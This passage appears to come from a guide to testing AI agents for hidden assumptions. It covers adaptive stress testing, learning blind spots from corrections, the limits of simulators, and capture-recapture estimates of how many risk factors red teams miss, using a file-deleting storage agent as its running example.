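In adaptive stress testing, a program learns which sequences of events in a simulator lead to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-warning device TCAS. The program controlled the random events in simulated flights, such as a pilot's decision to turn or climb. In simplified form, it tried to maximise

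Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) + R if the aircraft nearly collide, or Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − *d* if they do not.

Here *x*ₜ is the event at time *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, R is a bonus, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance gives the program something to improve before it has found any failure. The sum favours likely sequences because a pilot who swerves wildly at the last moment can defeat almost any system.

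The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to a warning, so the warning then sent them the wrong way. The program also found 25 near-collisions in 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, conflicting messages led all three aircraft to keep the same vertical speed, a problem the developers already knew about.

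Lee and colleagues also ran the old system, TCAS, and the new one, ACAS X, side by side to find encounters where only one failed. After 2,700 searches for each kind of failure, they had found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from ten starting positions, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting positions. A company could compare an agent's old and updated versions in the same way to check whether the update has introduced new failures.

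But the simulated pilots always obeyed a warning after a short delay, so the search couldn't produce a pilot who kept following an air traffic controller instead, as one had at Überlingen 16 years earlier. For the storage agent, a search could combine bounced emails, holidays and a full store in unexpected ways, but it couldn't include legal holds if the simulator has none.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a program to steer several simulated ships towards collisions with another ship, without full access to the simulation's internals. That ship's collision-avoidance system had a known weakness, because it dealt with nearby ships one at a time. The experiment therefore shows that a search can exploit a known weakness, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspected.

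Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating how often failures occur. A search for a failure doesn't estimate how often failures occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to settle on a single failure. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), research has been moving towards finding a variety of failures.

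### Learning blind spots from corrections

An agent can also learn where its world model is unreliable by watching a person or by receiving corrections. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defines a blind spot as a situation where different real states look the same to the agent and its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them. The paper's example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. The car can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

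A single correction proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of approvals can rule one out, because the next state that looks the same to the agent may be different. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate the risk in each situation, so that the agent could ask for help when the risk was high. The classifier can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see, such as an ambulance's size or colour. The storage agent could learn to ask about sales files if most held files belonged to the sales team, but it would have nothing to learn from if holds were spread evenly over all files.

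The researchers tested this in two simple video games with simulated supervisors. In a version of Flappy Bird, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned from a lenient supervisor's corrections scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. An agent that had learned from demonstrations and a later review of where it would have acted differently scored −373. A skilled player avoids danger, so the demonstrations contained little information about dangerous states. Similarly, a records manager who shows the storage agent how to tidy a store may never open the folder of evidence.

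More recently, Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks instead of ordinary tasks alone. Its success rate rose from 11% to 28% on new changed tasks and stayed about the same on unchanged ones. This training helps an agent recover from a change but doesn't produce a list of the agent's blind spots.

### The simulator's own assumptions

All these tests depend on an environment that somebody built, and its builders may have left out the same things as the agent's designers.

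Field tests can expose some of a simulator's mistakes. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes six drone faults found in simulation, four of which also occurred in real flights. The other two involved the drone's virtual boundary and emergency behaviour, which the simulator represented inaccurately. Comparing two simulators is less informative. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that agreement between them doesn't establish that either matches physical tests, and recommends documenting their assumptions and shared parts.

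Simulated people are a particular problem in tests of office agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people, more like one another, and less likely to object when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. If testers of the storage agent had such models play the file owners, the simulated owners would probably answer their emails, and the test would miss the weakness in line 5.

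A simulator can also be fairly accurate on average but wrong about rare cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a program that compares real and simulated delays. In its example data, the simulated average is 3.7 units too low, but the simulated 95th percentile is 14.1 units too low. The storage company could make the same comparison with owners' reply times, since the slowest replies are the ones that matter.

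### Withheld factors and later incidents

Even after testing every suspicion on its list, a red team doesn't know how much the list leaves out. Assessors can estimate this by withholding factors they already know about and counting how many the challengers recover. The blind comparisons of hazard methods hid only one or a few flaws in each system, whereas withholding a larger set gives a recovery rate.

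Suppose the assessors remove ten known factors from the description of the storage company, and a team names six of them. The recovery rate is 60%, but with only ten factors, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83%. If the team also named 18 genuine factors beyond those ten, and found them at the same rate, there would be 18 / 0.6 = 30 such factors in total.

Software testers have used this reasoning since 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in programs. Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). Withheld factors probably have the same problem, especially if they are invented, so it is better to take them from real incidents at other companies. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for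 example, plans future tests around faults reported by software developers, such as a tool that reports success but changes nothing.

Comparing the list with later incidents doesn't require planted factors. The red team dates its list before launch, and whenever something goes wrong, an assessor checks whether the list included the cause. This method requires waiting for incidents, and it can make a good team look bad. If the company fixes everything on the list, only the factors the team missed can still cause incidents. The company should therefore also count the harm its fixes prevent, for example by recording every time a new check stops the agent from deleting a held file.

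### The overlap estimate

The overlap between two independent teams gives an estimate without planted factors or a long wait. Suppose there are N factors to find. One team finds *n*₁ of them, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. If the second team is just as likely to find a factor whether or not the first team found it, its share of the first team's findings should be about the same as its share of all factors:

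*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / N, so N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one team finds 24 factors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, which leaves about eight still to be found.

The estimate depends heavily on who decides whether two findings are the same. With 16 matches instead of 12, it falls to 30, and with 8 it rises to 60. Groundless findings also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which checks this kind of estimate on links within a mathematical proof, compares false entries to "ghost individuals" in wildlife surveys.

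That paper uses a variant called the Chapman estimate, which suits small numbers better:

N = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 25 × 21 / 13 − 1 ≈ 39.4.

An approximate 95% interval for the total number of assumptions is 30 to 48. The teams have already found 32, so between 0 and 16 could remain. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving such an interval instead of a single number.

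The interval accounts for chance but not for blind spots the teams share. Suppose the company really has 60 relevant factors, and 20 of them are legal matters that neither team knows anything about. The teams could still find 24 and 20 of the other 40, with 12 in common. The estimate would again be 40, because the 20 legal factors don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula.

The estimate is also too low when the same factors are hard for both teams to find. Suppose that each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 30 easy factors and a 20% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 24 + 6 = 30 factors. The teams' findings overlap on an average of 30 × 0.8² = 19.2 easy factors and 30 × 0.2² = 1.2 hard ones, or 20.4 in total. The estimate is then 30 × 30 / 20.4 ≈ 44 factors, although there are 60.

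Two teams with different expertise, such as engineers and lawyers, may share few findings, which would make the estimate too high. That is usually the safer mistake because it encourages people to keep looking. Two language models with similar training are more likely to produce an estimate that is too low.

### The record in software inspection

Wildlife researchers use the same formula to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many marked ones they catch again. Software engineers began applying the formula to inspections in 1992. In early work by Eick and colleagues, nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

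Briand and colleagues used eight requirements documents with known defects, including some for a cash machine and a parking garage. Professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, and the defects were natural mistakes, not planted ones. For each document, the researchers tried every possible group of inspectors and compared several versions of the estimate with the true number of defects.

The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use, and even the preferred version for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, the best versions were those that allowed for differences in how hard defects are to find, with typical errors of 5% to 16%. An estimate from only two teams is therefore a rough guide at best.

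*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also attributes the low estimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and proposes a correction based on experience. Briand and others later tried to adjust estimates using errors from past inspections, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that this approach has theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

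Software inspection is also an easier case than assumption red teaming. Inspectors all read the same document, and its defects are on the page, whereas a legal hold may not appear in any document that either team receives. The overlap estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. If the teams have found 32 assumptions, an estimate of 40 is a good reason to continue, but an estimate of 33 is a poor reason to stop. One team running out of new ideas, as in the NASA robot experiments, is also a poor reason to stop.

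### From suspicion to decision

With a long list of suspicions, a red team can save work by doing the cheapest useful things first:

1. Check the facts. The legal department can tell the team in a few minutes whether any files are under a hold.
2. Make cheap repairs without waiting for a test. The company needs a way to pause all deletions whatever a test of legal holds shows.
3. Run a paired test if the agent's response is uncertain and a failure would be costly. The team should use a copy of the store, so that no real evidence disappears.
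4. If the agent fails, redesign it and repeat the test in both environments. An agent that has stopped deleting anything will pass the legal-hold test, but it will no longer do its job.
5. Search for combinations of conditions that defeat the repair, such as a new hold on a file that is already in the recycle bin.
6. Set a signpost for any assumption that is true today but could fail later.
7. Have another team make its own list before it sees the first one, then estimate how many factors remain. Even if the estimate is low, deleted files should still spend 30 days in the recycle bin.

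A null result, in which the agent does equally well in both environments, may not mean that the agent lacks the suspected assumption. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have detected a flaw. The storage agent might leave a held file alone because it understood the notice, or because the testers set the file's date wrongly and the file didn't count as old.

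Testers can check for this by running an agent that should fail. The original agent, which knows only its six lines, should delete nearly every held file. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Deletions in the environment without a hold also help, because they show the agent was willing to delete such files.

If the agent deletes no held files in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 100 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. With the earlier figures, a 3% rate would mean an expected loss of 0.15 per old file, which is well below the gain from harmless deletions. If the loss from deleting a held file were 50,000 instead of 500, the expected loss would be 15 per old file, and 100 clean runs would be far too few to rule out a net loss.

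A null result, even from a well-designed test, applies only to the tested condition in similar environments. For example, an agent that respects every notice from the legal department may still delete a file that the accountants open once a year.
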